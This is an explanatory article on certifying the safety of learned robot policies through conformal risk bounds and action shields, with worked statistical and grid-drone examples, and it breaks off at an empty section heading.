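# Conformal risk bounds and action shielding for certifying the safety of learned robot policies

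## What would it take to certify a learned robot policy?

A learned robot policy is a program that chooses a robot's movements, made by training a neural network on examples instead of writing out rules. Certifying it means accepting, on stated evidence, that the robot will stay within stated safety limits. Engineers can read a conventional industrial robot's program, calculate the forces and put a fence around the arm. They cannot read a trained network with billions of adjustable numbers in the same way, and the robots that run on these networks increasingly work outside fences. Two lines of research try to supply a guarantee from outside the network. Conformal methods use a set of test cases to bound how often something goes wrong. Shields check each action before the robot carries it out, and block or replace the ones that look unsafe.

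### A loop of observing and acting

An embodied policy chooses physical actions based on sensor readings, and each action affects the readings it receives next. The state of the world at step t, written sₜ, consists of the positions and velocities of the arm, the objects and any people. The policy has no direct access to this state. It receives an observation oₜ, usually one or more camera images together with the robot's joint positions, and outputs an action aₜ, such as a speed for the gripper or a torque for each joint. Physics then determines the next state, sₜ₊₁, and the loop repeats until the task is finished or has failed. One complete run is called an episode.

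Safety is defined by a set U of unsafe states, and an episode contains a violation if any of its states belongs to U. Some unsafe states are easy to specify. *From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of safety in physical AI systems, points to ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for robots that work beside people, which lists the force, pressure and energy that a human body can tolerate. A force sensor can check such a limit.

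Other hazards are harder to define this way. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (Kim, Park et al., 2026) uses "safety" to cover four things: physical harm, breaches of the required order of steps, situations in which the robot should no longer run on its own, and dangerous or misread instructions. A kitchen robot may stay within every force limit while setting a plastic bowl on a hot burner. Whether it is safe to open a valve can depend on which other valve the robot closed a minute earlier, so the state has to include a record of past steps for U to include such violations.

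Many of the newest embodied policies are vision-language-action models (VLAs). In a VLA, a visual encoder converts camera images into numerical features, a language model combines those features with a written instruction, and an action decoder converts the result into motor commands. Developers first train the encoder and the language model on images and text from the internet, then train the system on demonstrations, many of them recordings of a person steering a robot through a task. Open X-Embodiment, a widely used collection, holds about a million demonstrations from 22 kinds of robot, according to *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks on VLAs and defenses against them.

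The usual training method is behavior cloning. It adjusts the network until the policy gives high probability to whatever the demonstrator did. In symbols, training minimizes the average over demonstrations of

−Σₜ log π(aₜ | o₁, …, oₜ, l),

where l is the instruction and π(aₜ | o₁, …, oₜ, l) is the probability that the policy assigns to the demonstrator's action at step t. The unsafe set U appears nowhere in this expression. Careful demonstrators pass on careful habits, but the objective has no term that makes a slip which bruises someone cost more than a slip which spills water. Whatever safety the trained policy has, it has by way of the examples, and someone has to establish it separately.

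### The four parts of a certificate

A certificate here is a claim that needs four parts to be usable: the event to avoid, the probability allowed for it, the conditions under which the claim holds, and the level of confidence the evidence supports. A hypothetical example is: "For episodes at this workstation, with these parts and trained staff nearby, the probability that the arm presses on a person with more than the permitted force is at most 1 in 1,000 per episode, and we have 95% confidence in this bound."

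The probability needs a unit, such as per episode, because a robot that averages one violation in 1,000 episodes and completes 1,000 episodes a day would commit about one violation a day. The test conditions matter just as much, because results from one workstation may not apply after the camera angle changes or when a visitor in loose sleeves is present.

The probability in a safety claim describes future episodes, while the confidence level accounts for the risk that the test runs were lucky. Suppose a policy completes n independent test episodes without a violation. If its true violation rate were 1 in 1,000, the chance of this would be 0.999ⁿ, which first drops below 5% at n = 2,995. A tester therefore needs nearly 3,000 clean episodes to claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, or more than 4,700 episodes if one violation occurs. That is a lot of robot time for one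 policy at one workstation, and a developer who retrains the policy has in principle to start again.

Most published figures about robots are of another kind, such as task success rates. On November 10, 2026, Google DeepMind announced Gemini Robotics 2.5, a vision-language-action (VLA) model, and reported a proof of concept with the carmaker Mercedes-Benz. Apptronik's humanoid robot Apollo 2 picked and packed car parts with a 96% success rate, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Releases Benchmark for Robotics Jailbreak Resistance* (2026). At plants in Hungary and Germany, the robot took metal brackets out of bulk bins in the order the production line needed them and placed them in sorted containers. Google DeepMind did not disclose the number of trials or how long the task took, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026).

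The 96% figure falls short on all four parts. First, it measures the wrong event, which is task completion rather than harm. In a failed attempt, the robot might leave a bracket in the bin or drop it on someone's foot. In a successful attempt, it might still hit someone with its elbow on the way to the container. Kim and colleagues warn about this second case, where unsafe behavior persists despite nominal success. Based on the success rate alone, the rate of harm could be anything from zero upward.

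The number of trials is also missing, so the precision of the 96% success rate is unknown. If it came from 48 successes in 50 attempts, a standard 95% confidence interval would run from about 86% to 99.5%. With 960 successes in 1,000, it would run from about 95% to 97%.

The same model's results on other tasks show that a success rate measured under one set of conditions is little guide to the rate under another. In the company's tests, reported by 智东西 in *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026), the model closed the lid of a toolbox in 93% of attempts, moved a hanging mug to a table in 75%, and swept rubbish into a dustpan in 52%. All of these were large improvements on the previous model, which had scored 0% on the lid and the dustpan. Google DeepMind offered the results as evidence of growing skill, and they are good evidence of that.

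Even a safety figure can be the wrong one for certifying a robot policy. In the same announcement, the company reported 99.5% "jailbreak resistance" for Gemini 4 Argon, a different model. A jailbreak is an instruction worded to get a system past its safety rules, for instance by disguising a dangerous request as a routine one. Refusing such requests is important, but a robot that refuses all of them can still make physical errors, such as dropping a bracket.

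### Why inspecting the network is hard

For small networks with a few inputs, researchers can use the network's weights to prove mathematically that no input can produce a dangerous command. Such a proof would be an attractive alternative to expensive testing, but researchers face several obstacles in producing one for a VLA.

The first obstacle is the inputs. A single color image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, and a vision-language-action (VLA) model may receive several images per step along with an instruction and joint readings. OpenVLA, an openly available model that Li and colleagues describe, has seven billion parameters. Even with unlimited computing power, a safety proof would need a precise description of which images count as "a hand is between the gripper and the table", and nobody has a formula for that. If the arm hides the hand from the camera, the image does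 not contain the needed information, and no property of the network can make up for that.

A proof that a policy's output is acceptable for one image covers only one step, and each action changes the next image. Suppose a policy makes a mistake with probability 1 in 1,000 at every step of a 500-step episode. If the mistakes are independent and the robot recovers from each, the expected number per episode is 0.5, and about 39% of episodes contain at least one. But the robot may not recover. Demonstrators seldom make mistakes on purpose, so a policy trained on their recordings has few examples of how to recover, and one mistake can put the robot in a situation where another is more likely. In the worst case, where every step after the first mistake is also a mistake, the same 1-in-1,000 rate gives an expected 107 mistakes per episode.

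Real failures fall between those extremes and can take time to appear. Kim and colleagues describe errors that begin when the robot misreads a scene, go unnoticed through several subtasks and become apparent only when it touches something. Feng and colleagues add that in a closed physical loop, the dynamics can amplify a fault before anything corrects it. An arm swinging a heavy object cannot stop at once, even if the next command is correct.

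The remaining difficulty is that safety checks take time. An arm moving at one meter per second travels ten centimeters in a tenth of a second, so a check that takes that long may be correct but too late. Li and colleagues treat this as a basic trade-off between safety and capability in VLAs. Many of these models also output a chunk of several future actions from one observation, which makes motion smoother. But the later actions in a chunk are based on an outdated image, and a person may have stepped forward since the camera recorded it.

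Li and colleagues list "certified robustness for embodied trajectories" among the field's open problems. Certified robustness usually means a proof that a network's output will not change in a harmful way when its input changes by up to a stated amount. A trajectory is the whole sequence of states and actions in an episode. Certifying a trajectory is much more demanding than certifying an image classifier, because the proof has to hold over hundreds of rounds of the loop.

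The agenda also includes defenses that work in the physical world, safety-aware training, a unified architecture for safety checks during operation, and standardized evaluation paired with the transfer of results from simulation to real robots. This transfer matters for the 3,000 clean episodes because a simulator can run them overnight, but its violation rate is useful only if someone can bound how far it differs from the real rate. Conformal methods are one candidate for finding that bound, since they can use a limited number of real runs to bound the error of a prediction.

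### Two guarantees from outside

Kim and colleagues divide the evidence for robot safety into formal guarantees, statistical evidence, and empirical evidence. Formal guarantees are proved from a model of the robot and its surroundings, while empirical evidence consists of reports that a method worked in trials. Most of what developers publish about VLAs, including the Gemini figures, is empirical. Conformal methods are meant to provide statistical evidence, and shields, in their original form, are meant to provide formal guarantees.

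A conformal method needs no knowledge of the policy network's internals and no equations for the robot's motion, which is its main attraction for VLAs. The tester collects a calibration set, a group of cases with known outcomes that were not used in training, and gives each case a score that is higher when a prediction was worse or an action looked riskier. The tester then uses the scores to set a threshold, such as the level of estimated risk above which the robot must stop and ask for help. If new cases come from the same source as the calibration cases, the threshold has a known error rate on them. This condition can fail because robots move between sites and their own behavior changes what they encounter. The guarantee is also an average over all cases, so a policy could meet its bound overall and still do badly with, for example, people in wheelchairs if they were rare in the calibration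 set.

A shield sits between the policy and the motors. For each action the policy proposes, the shield uses a model to predict what would happen next, then either allows the action or substitutes a fallback such as braking. Feng and colleagues argue for safeguards of this type because a text filter cannot check whether a movement is physically safe. An instruction with no harmful words can still lead to a dangerous motion in a cluttered room. A well-built shield addresses the trajectory problem. If it allows only actions that leave at least one safe action available afterward, then by induction the robot never enters U, whatever the policy proposes. This guarantee holds only as far as the model is accurate. Kim and colleagues consider shields rigorous under modeled dynamics but find formal support weak for long tasks with a lot of physical contact, which make up much of what people want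 these robots to do. Where no trustworthy equations exist, engineers train the shield's model on data as well, and its predictions then carry errors of unknown size. Engineers can combine the two approaches by using calibration data to bound those errors.

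## What does a conformal bound promise?

Suppose a robot arm shares a workbench with a person, and a trained model predicts where the person's hand will be half a second from now. The model is sometimes wrong, by an amount nobody knows in advance. Conformal prediction uses a record of the model's past errors to compute a margin around each new prediction, with a stated probability that the hand will be inside it. Vladimir Vovk and collaborators began developing the idea in the late 1990s. The stated probability holds for any model, good or bad. But it is an average, and readers who forget what it averages over will overestimate the robot's safety.

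### From past errors to a margin

The most common version is split conformal prediction. In this example, the calibration set consists of n recorded moments for which the tester knows both the model's prediction and the hand's true position. The calculation has three steps:

1. Compute a score for each moment, in this case the distance between the predicted and the true position.
2. Sort the n scores and take the k-th smallest as the threshold, where k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉. Here α is the error rate the tester will accept, and the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number.
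3. Around each new prediction, draw a circle whose radius is the threshold. This circle is the prediction set.

With n = 99 and α = 0.05, k is 100 × 0.95 = 95. If the 95th smallest error was 12 centimeters, the hand will be within 12 centimeters of its predicted position with a probability of at least 95%, so the robot keeps its gripper outside that radius.

The proof is a counting argument. Suppose the new moment is exchangeable with the 99 calibration moments, meaning that any reordering of the 100 would have been equally probable. Then, ignoring ties, the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 among all the scores. The hand is inside the circle exactly when the new score is no larger than the 95th smallest calibration score. This happens when its rank is 95 or lower, which has probability 95/100. In general, the probability is k/(n + 1), which is at least 1 − α and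 exceeds it by less than 1/(n + 1).

The "+ 1" matters most when data are scarce. With 20 calibration moments, a tester who took the score that 95% of them do not exceed would use the 19th smallest, and the true coverage would be 19/21, or about 90%. The formula gives the 20th smallest and a coverage of 20/21. With 18 moments or fewer, k is larger than n, so no recorded error is large enough to serve as the threshold, and the circle has to include the whole bench.

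The proof doesn't require an accurate model. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, note that the guarantee holds even if the scores are random noise, although the sets are then useless. A poor hand predictor might need a 60-centimeter circle, which would keep the arm from doing any work. The choice of score therefore determines how useful the result is. For example, if the tester divides each error by the model's estimate of its uncertainty, the circle is larger in confusing scenes than in easy ones.

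### Bounding harm directly

A certifier cares more about how often the robot does harm than about whether a hand was inside a circle. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) introduced a way to extend conformal prediction to any loss that has a maximum value B and never increases as the system becomes more cautious. Suppose a model gives each proposed action a risk score, and the robot executes the action only if its score is at most τ. The loss is 1 if the robot executes the action and causes a violation, and 0 otherwise, so B = 1. Lowering τ makes the robot refuse more actions, which never increases this loss.

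The tester tries a list of candidate thresholds on the calibration set and keeps the largest τ for which

(n/(n + 1)) × (average calibration loss at τ) + B/(n + 1) ≤ α.

The expected loss on the next case is then at most α. With 99 calibration decisions and v violations among the executed ones, the left-hand side is (v + 1)/100, so the tester can accept at most four violations when α = 0.05. Split conformal prediction is a special case of this rule, with a loss of 1 whenever the true answer falls outside the set. For the same α and 99 scores, its threshold is the 95th smallest score, which has exactly four scores above it, matching the limit of four violations.

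The rule can be explained by first supposing that the tester already knows the outcome of the next case. The tester could then choose the largest τ for which the average loss over all n + 1 cases is at most α. This choice does not depend on the order of the cases, so under exchangeability each of them is equally likely to be the next one, and the expected loss on the next case is the average, at most α. The real tester does not know the next outcome and uses the worst possible loss, B, in its place. The resulting τ is the same or more cautious, and a more cautious τ cannot increase the loss.

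The term B/(n + 1) also sets the smallest limit α that the method can support. With 99 calibration cases, that limit is 1/100 even if there are no violations, and a limit of 1 in 1,000 needs at least 999 cases. If α is below the minimum, the method returns the most cautious setting available, which for a robot may mean never moving.

The bound is fairly tight above that floor. When cases are independent and losses vary smoothly, the expected loss is at least α − 2B/(n + 1). In one experiment, Angelopoulos and colleagues calibrated a model that marks polyps in gut images, with a 10% limit on the average share of polyp pixels it missed. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, each with 1,000 calibration images, the average was 9.87%.

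Robots can break the requirement that caution never increases the loss. An arm that halts more often while carrying a pan of hot oil may spill more. According to a proof in the 2022 paper, the ordinary procedure can then give an expected loss close to the maximum, B, whatever α the tester chose. One repair is to replace the loss at each setting with the largest loss at that setting or any more cautious one. This restores the guarantee but makes the robot very cautious if the loss rises and falls a lot as caution increases.

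Two papers from 2026 offer less drastic options. Aldirawi, Li and Guo (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses*, show that when the tester uses n calibration cases to choose among m candidate settings, the risk can exceed α by an amount that scales as √(log m / n). Ignoring the constant factor, this amount is about 0.22 for 100 settings and 99 cases, which is far larger than a 5% limit, and about 0.02 with 10,000 cases. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) shows that the guarantee depends on stability, which means roughly that adding or removing one calibration case has little effect on the loss at the chosen setting. A monotone loss ensures stability, but other procedures can also be stable.

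### One calibration set, many robots

The 95% in the workbench example is an average over both which moments happened to end up in the calibration set and which moment comes next. But a manufacturer calibrates once and installs the same threshold in every robot it sells. The coverage is then fixed, and the manufacturer does not know whether it is above or below 95%.

The textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) gives the distribution of coverage across calibration sets. If the cases are independent draws from one source, a stronger condition than exchangeability, coverage follows a Beta distribution with mean 1 − α and variance α(1 − α)/(n + 2). For n = 99 calibration cases and α = 0.05, the standard deviation is 2.2 percentage points. About 44% of calibration sets give coverage below 95%, and about one in twenty gives an error rate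 above 9%, nearly twice the nominal 5%.

This luck persists however many robots share the same calibration set. *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction* (2023) derives the distribution of coverage over a batch of future cases that share one calibration set. As the batch grows, the observed coverage converges to a value that is drawn from that same Beta distribution and fixed by the calibration set. Further cases only give a more precise estimate of that value.

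Whether this matters depends on who relies on the bound. In *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*, Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2021) designed a system that warns drivers of an imminent collision. They argue that the average can reassure a single driver, who will rarely face more than one such emergency, but may be much less reassuring to a company with a large fleet, whose failures can happen together. A certifier is in the same position as the company.

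More calibration data helps, though slowly. With 999 cases and α = 0.05, the standard deviation is still about 0.7 points. The tester can also choose a stricter threshold and attach a confidence level to it, and *Learn then Test* is a general recipe for this. Its guarantee has two numbers. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the calibration set, the true risk at the chosen threshold is at most α. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, treat the choice of threshold as a series of hypothesis tests:

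1. For each candidate threshold, assume that its true risk is above α.
2. Compute a p-value, which bounds the probability of seeing so few violations in the calibration set if that assumption were true.
3. Reject the assumption where the p-value is small enough, with a correction for having tested many candidates.
4. Use any threshold for which the assumption has been ruled out. If there are none, certify nothing.

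With 99 calibration decisions, α = 0.05 and δ = 0.05, the recipe allows one violation, while conformal risk control allows four. If the true rate were 5%, a sample of 99 would contain at most one violation 3.9% of the time, which is below δ, and at most two 12% of the time, which is above it. In the workbench example, the radius is therefore the 98th smallest error instead of the 95th.

Correcting for many tests can make each one much harder to pass. The simplest correction, Bonferroni, divides δ by the number of candidates. With 100 candidates, each p-value would have to be below 0.0005, and even 99 decisions without a violation give a p-value of 0.006, which is too high. Fixed sequence testing avoids dividing δ. The tester chooses the order in advance, usually from the most cautious threshold to the least, and stops at the first one that fails. Learn then Test needs independent calibration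 cases but not a monotone loss.

Conformal risk control can support a limit of 1 in 1,000 with 999 clean cases, while the standard calculation for a certificate with 95% confidence needs 2,995. Conformal risk control needs fewer because it only limits the average rate over all calibration sets. After calibration with 999 cases, the true rate at the chosen threshold can still be above 1 in 1,000 for up to 37% of those sets.

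### Average cases and particular people

The guarantee also averages over situations, so it can hold even when results are poor for a rare group, such as people in wheelchairs. Angelopoulos and Bates give the example of a population with 90% of people in group A and 10% in group B. If the prediction sets are always right for group A and always wrong for group B, coverage is still the promised 90%. Statisticians call a guarantee that holds on average marginal, and one that holds for a particular group or input conditional.

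When inputs are continuous, no method can give a useful guarantee for every single input without further assumptions. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove in their textbook that any method with a guarantee for every input must return intervals of infinite average length when it predicts a number. The calibration data almost never contain the exact input being tested, so they cannot rule out that the model is very wrong there. This applies to robots that work from camera images, because practically every image is new.

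A tester can provide a guarantee for each of a few named groups by sorting the calibration cases by group and computing a separate threshold for each. Each group then needs at least 19 cases for a 5% limit, and many more to keep its coverage from depending heavily on which cases happen to be drawn. Someone also has to think of each group beforehand. Even though rain is an easy condition to anticipate, Luo and colleagues leave to future work a driver warning that would keep its guarantee whether or not it is raining.

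A 95% guarantee for each prediction can leave far fewer than 95% of episodes free of errors. If a robot makes 20 independent predictions with the same threshold, the textbook's result guarantees only a probability of 0.95²⁰, about 36%, that all of them are right, and with a large calibration set the true figure is close to that. Successive moments in an episode are not independent, so the real figure may be higher, but the per-prediction bound does not guarantee that. To get a guarantee for whole episodes, a tester can use the largest error in each episode as its score. Then n counts episodes, so the tester needs correspondingly more data. *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) surveys ways to use conformal guarantees to check an autonomous system before deployment and to design its controller.

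### Harmful and executed, or harmful given executed

Many safety systems let a robot abstain when the estimated risk is too high. The bound in the earlier example limits actions that are both executed and harmful, as a share of all decisions. The share of executed actions that are harmful is larger, because it excludes the decisions where the robot abstained. With a limit of 5%, at most 50 of 1,000 decisions on average lead to an action that is both executed and harmful. If the robot acts in 800 of the 1,000 cases, up to 50 of those 800 actions, or 6.25%, may be harmful. If it acts in only 100, up to half of its actions may be harmful.

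*CORA* (2026), a paper on a safeguard for software agents that operate phone apps, makes this mistake. The safeguard uses conformal risk control with the loss described above, which is 1 for an action that is executed and harmful, and correctly bounds the average of that loss over all decisions. But the explanation given to users is that a setting of 0.01 ensures "no more than 1% of autonomous actions are harmful". If the agent acted by itself in half of all decisions, the bound would allow up to 2% of its autonomous actions to be harmful.

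Both quantities are useful. *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control* (2026) defines them separately, as marginal and selective deployment risk, and notes that limiting the marginal risk also limits the total risk that accumulates over many cases. That suits an operator who counts injuries per month, but the selective limit is more useful to a person standing next to the arm as it starts to move. When harm is rare, a threshold chosen to meet the marginal limit may also block nothing. If only 3% of a policy's proposed actions are harmful, a robot that executes every proposed action still meets a 5% limit.

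The conditional share is harder to bound because it can rise as the robot becomes more cautious. Suppose 4 of 80 executed actions are harmful, or 5%. If a stricter threshold blocks 20 of those actions, all harmless, the share rises to 4 of 60, or 6.7%. Basic conformal risk control therefore does not apply, but Learn then Test does. Angelopoulos and colleagues use it to bound the error rate of an image classifier that may decline to answer. They count only the images it answered and exclude thresholds at which it answered fewer than 25.

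With 99 calibration decisions and a limit of 5%, the choice of claim makes the following difference to the number of harmful executed actions a tester can accept:

| Claim | Harmful executed actions allowed |
|---|---|
| Harmful and executed, on average over calibration sets | 4 |
| Harmful and executed, with 95% confidence | 1 |
| Harmful given executed, with 95% confidence, if the robot executes 80 of the 99 | 0 |

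A robot can satisfy any of these claims by doing almost nothing, so a buyer also needs to know how often it acts. *Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2025) chooses settings to meet both a target for how often the model answers and a limit on the risk when it does. *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2026) jointly bounds the risk among accepted outputs, the share of cases accepted, and the overall benefit after a penalty for deferring to someone else, all with a single confidence level.

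### Missed alarms and false alarms

The warning system of Luo and colleagues bounds a different share, the missed-alarm rate, which is the fraction of unsafe situations that pass without an alert. They call the limit ε. Restricting the claim to unsafe situations makes it much more meaningful. If 1% of all situations are unsafe, a system that never gives a warning is wrong only 1% of the time, so it would meet a 5% limit on overall errors even though its missed-alarm rate is 100%.

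In the driving version, the Trajectron++ model predicts where nearby road users will go. The system then computes a predicted distance to them, counting anything in the car's path as closer than something beside it. To set the threshold, the tester uses only recorded situations that were unsafe, meaning the true distance fell below a safety limit. The proof uses the same counting argument as before, in which a new unsafe situation is equally likely to take any rank among the recorded ones. With 19 recorded unsafe situations, the system could warn whenever the predicted distance is no larger than the largest predicted distance among the 19, and it would miss a new unsafe situation with probability at most 1 in 20.

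The method generally needs about 1/ε unsafe examples. For a 5% limit, Luo and colleagues recommend about 30, which leaves some slack. They say a standard statistical guarantee needs a number proportional to 1/ε², and their formula gives about 600 examples for a 5% limit with 95% confidence. This comparison overstates the conformal method's advantage, because the formula comes from Hoeffding's inequality, a general-purpose bound that is loose when errors are rare. An exact binomial calculation needs only 59 unsafe examples for the same guarantee, provided there are no missed alarms. The conformal method needs at least 19, but its guarantee doesn't include the 95% confidence level.

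A limit on missed alarms does not restrict false alarms, which are warnings in safe situations, so a system can meet the limit by always warning. Luo and colleagues tested this with a robot gripper, using simulated objects and a network that predicts whether a grasp will succeed. They counted a grasp as unsafe if it would fail. With the missed-alarm limit ε at 5%, the system missed 5% of failures and gave false alarms on 11% of good grasps. With ε at 10%, it missed 10% and gave false alarms on 4%. When they replaced the network's prediction with random noise, the missed-alarm rate stayed within its limit, as the proof guarantees, but the system gave false alarms on 90% to 95% of good grasps.

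Too little data has a similar effect. Luo and colleagues prove that if a warning system relies only on how the scores rank, its false-alarm rate is at least 1 − (T + 1)ε, where T is the number of unsafe examples. With nine unsafe examples and a limit ε of 5%, at least half of all safe situations would trigger an alert.

The system did better on nuScenes, a collection of 20-second driving scenes from Boston and Singapore. With 50 to 70 unsafe examples for calibration, it kept missed alarms within the theoretical bound and false alarms well below 1%. But even a low false-alarm rate can produce mostly false alerts, because safe situations are so much more common than unsafe ones. If the gripper's rates of 5% for missed alarms and 11% for false alarms applied to 10,000 situations, 100 of them unsafe, the system would catch 95 of the unsafe ones and give 1,089 false alerts, so about 92% of its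 alerts would be false. The guarantee covers only whether an alert sounds, and a person who gets that many false ones may start to ignore them.

Luo and colleagues also measured how much the missed-alarm rate varied over 100 random splits of a second driving dataset, from the company Lyft. At a limit of 6%, the variance was 0.0014, which they consider very low. It corresponds to a standard deviation of 3.7 percentage points, more than half the limit. Some of that variation comes from the small number of unsafe situations in each test set. The splits reshuffled separate scenes, so they provide little evidence about a fleet whose cars drive through the same snowstorm.

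The guarantee depends only on the unsafe examples, so it still holds if danger becomes more or less frequent, as long as the kinds of dangerous situations stay the same. The drawback is that every calibration example has to be a situation that went wrong. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) tries to make fuller use of each example. In a test with a quadcopter drone, its method used the same 25 unsafe flights both to learn what danger looks like and to set the threshold, while most of the alternatives tested had to reserve 10 flights for calibration. The method outperformed all the alternatives except a random forest adjusted for the scarcity of unsafe examples, which did about as well. With 25 unsafe flights, the lowest missed-alarm rate the method can guarantee is 1/26, or 3.8%, and guaranteeing a rate of 1 in 1,000 would take 999 unsafe flights.

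## How does a shield stop an unsafe action?

A robot rolling toward a wall violates nothing until it touches the wall, and by then no command can help. *Human-AI Safety* (2024) describes this as the fundamental problem of safety-critical control: an action that looks harmless now can lead to a state from which failure is unavoidable. A shield therefore has to judge each action by what could follow from it. To do that, it needs four things:

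- a specification, which says which states belong to the unsafe set U;
- a model of what each action does to the robot and its surroundings;
- an estimate of the current state;
- a fallback to use when it rejects the policy's action.

The policy itself is not on the list, so a developer who retrains the policy can keep the shield.

### Before or after the policy chooses

A pre-shield gives the policy a list of allowed actions to choose from. A post-shield checks the action the policy has chosen and replaces it if it is not allowed. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) shows how to convert each type into the other. The actions that a post-shield would leave unchanged become the list for a pre-shield. To convert a pre-shield into a post-shield, the shield replaces any choice that is not on the list with a safe one.

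The difference matters most during reinforcement learning, in which a policy learns by trial and error from rewards. According to *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025), an overview in Communications of the ACM, a pre-shield is simple to add to some standard learning algorithms because they accept a list of forbidden actions as an extra input. A post-shield is easier to attach to other algorithms but can mislead them. If the shield replaces the policy's left turn with a right turn and the robot earns a reward, the algorithm may credit the left turn. Crediting the action the robot actually took avoids this. *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (2023) found that pre-shielded agents did better than post-shielded ones.

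A post-shield also needs a rule for choosing the replacement action. The basic version in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) uses a fixed safe action for each situation. If the policy ranks its options, the shield can instead take the highest-ranked safe one. Many robot policies, including most VLAs, output a motion directly and have no list of actions from which a shield could remove the unsafe ones, so a post-shield suits them better.

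### A game against the wind

Könighofer and colleagues explain the absolute shield, which allows no risk, with a delivery drone that flies over a grid of cells, some of which contain buildings. Columns have numbers and rows have letters, starting with A at the bottom. The wind blows from the southwest, so a drone that flies north from 4A may arrive in 4B or drift into 5B, which contains a building.

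The absolute shield ignores how likely the drift is. It treats the flight as a game in which the drone picks an action and an opponent then picks any outcome that the model considers possible. The shield's designer solves the game before the flight:

1. Mark every unsafe state as dangerous.
2. Also mark each state in which every action has at least one possible outcome that is already marked.
3. Repeat step 2 until it adds nothing.
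4. In each remaining state, allow only the actions whose possible outcomes are all unmarked.

Suppose the building fills column 5 from row A to row D, and the drone can fly only north or east. The first pass marks 4A, 4B and 4C, because flying east from them hits the building and flying north might. It leaves 4D unmarked, since a drone there can fly north and clear the roof. The second pass adds 3A and 3B, the third adds 2A, and the fourth adds nothing. 2A is three columns from the building, but if the drone keeps flying north and drifts each time, it passes through 3B and 4C and hits the building at 5D. In 1A, the shield allows north and blocks east, because flying east could end in 2A.

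Every unmarked state keeps at least one allowed action, so a drone that starts in an unmarked state can stay out of danger indefinitely. The shield blocks only actions that risk entering a marked state, so it doesn't affect a policy that never takes them. In a simulation by Könighofer and colleagues, a drone learned to deliver packages, with a second drone modeled as trying to hit it. The shielded policy never violated the safety rule, even during training, and learned the task in a fraction of the time an unshielded one needed.

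### Allowing a small risk

An absolute shield gives a one-in-a-million gust the same weight as a steady wind. In many settings this would forbid almost everything, because no drone can rule out every erratic move by other aircraft. A probabilistic shield uses the probabilities instead. Let Vₖ(s) be the lowest probability of reaching an unsafe state within k steps from state s, if the robot acts as safely as possible. For unsafe states this is 1. For all others, V₀(s) = 0 and

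Vₖ(s) = minₐ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) Vₖ₋₁(s′),

where P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a leads from s to s′. The shield allows action a in state s if

Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) Vₕ₋₁(s′) ≤ λ.

Here λ is the per-action limit and h is the horizon, the number of steps the shield looks ahead. The horizon is usually finite, because an event with even a tiny probability at every step will almost certainly happen eventually. Designers can set the horizon to the length of the mission, the battery life or the time a safety procedure takes.

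Suppose the drone drifts on 5% of its moves. For a horizon of several steps, the lowest achievable risk after each action in the bottom row is as follows:

| Cell | Risk after flying north | Risk after flying east | Absolute shield allows | Shield with λ = 3% allows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | 0 | 0.01% | north | both |
| 2A | 0.01% | 0.7% | nothing | both |
| 3A | 0.7% | 14.0% | nothing | north |
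| 4A | 14.3% | 100% | nothing | nothing |

A drone that keeps flying north from cell 2A crashes only if it drifts three times in a row, which has a probability of 0.05³, or 0.0125%. The probabilistic shield lets the drone continue, but the absolute shield treats 2A as a stuck state. Cell 4A is a stuck state for both shields.

*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* includes a similar test with 5% wind and a horizon of 20 steps. The unshielded policy learned to take the shortest route, through a narrow gap close to the buildings. With λ at 3% or 5%, the policy still flew between the buildings but kept slightly farther from them. With λ at zero, it flew around them and earned a lower final reward. Stricter limits led to fewer violations during training, and the policies with λ at 3% and 5% learned faster than the others.

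The limit λ applies to each action separately, and the calculation assumes that the robot will act as safely as possible afterward. If a policy keeps taking allowed risks, its total risk over an episode can therefore exceed λ. A shield could limit the total risk instead, but Heck and colleagues prove that every such shield blocks some policies that are within the limit.

The proof relies on a small example. A coin flip sends a robot into the left or the right room, each with a harmless action and one that is certain to cause harm, and the limit on total risk is 50%. A policy that takes the harmful action in only one room is within the limit, while one that takes it in both is certain to cause harm. When the robot is in the left room and proposes the harmful action, the shield has no information about what the policy would have done in the right room. Blocking the action may therefore interfere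 with an acceptable policy, but allowing harmful actions in both rooms can raise the total risk to 100%.

Heck and colleagues therefore settle for shields that keep the total within the limit and allow as much as they can. One version takes earlier choices into account and starts by allowing only the safest actions. After each episode, it adds actions that the policy tried to take, provided the worst policy it would then allow still meets the limit. They tested it on a simulated power-management task with a policy that ignored safety and failed 47.9% of the time. A simpler shield, which blocks an action only if it raises the lowest achievable risk by more than a set amount, left that rate unchanged at limits of 1%, 5% and 20%. The new shield reduced it to 1.0%, 4.7% and 6.2%, respectively.

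This shield can still be restrictive. In the larger of two drone-delivery tests, with a limit of 5%, it allowed about 25% of a reckless policy's choices, compared with 16% for the absolute shield. Speed was less of a problem, since this shield handled at least 700 checks per second on a single processor core.

### Enough room to brake

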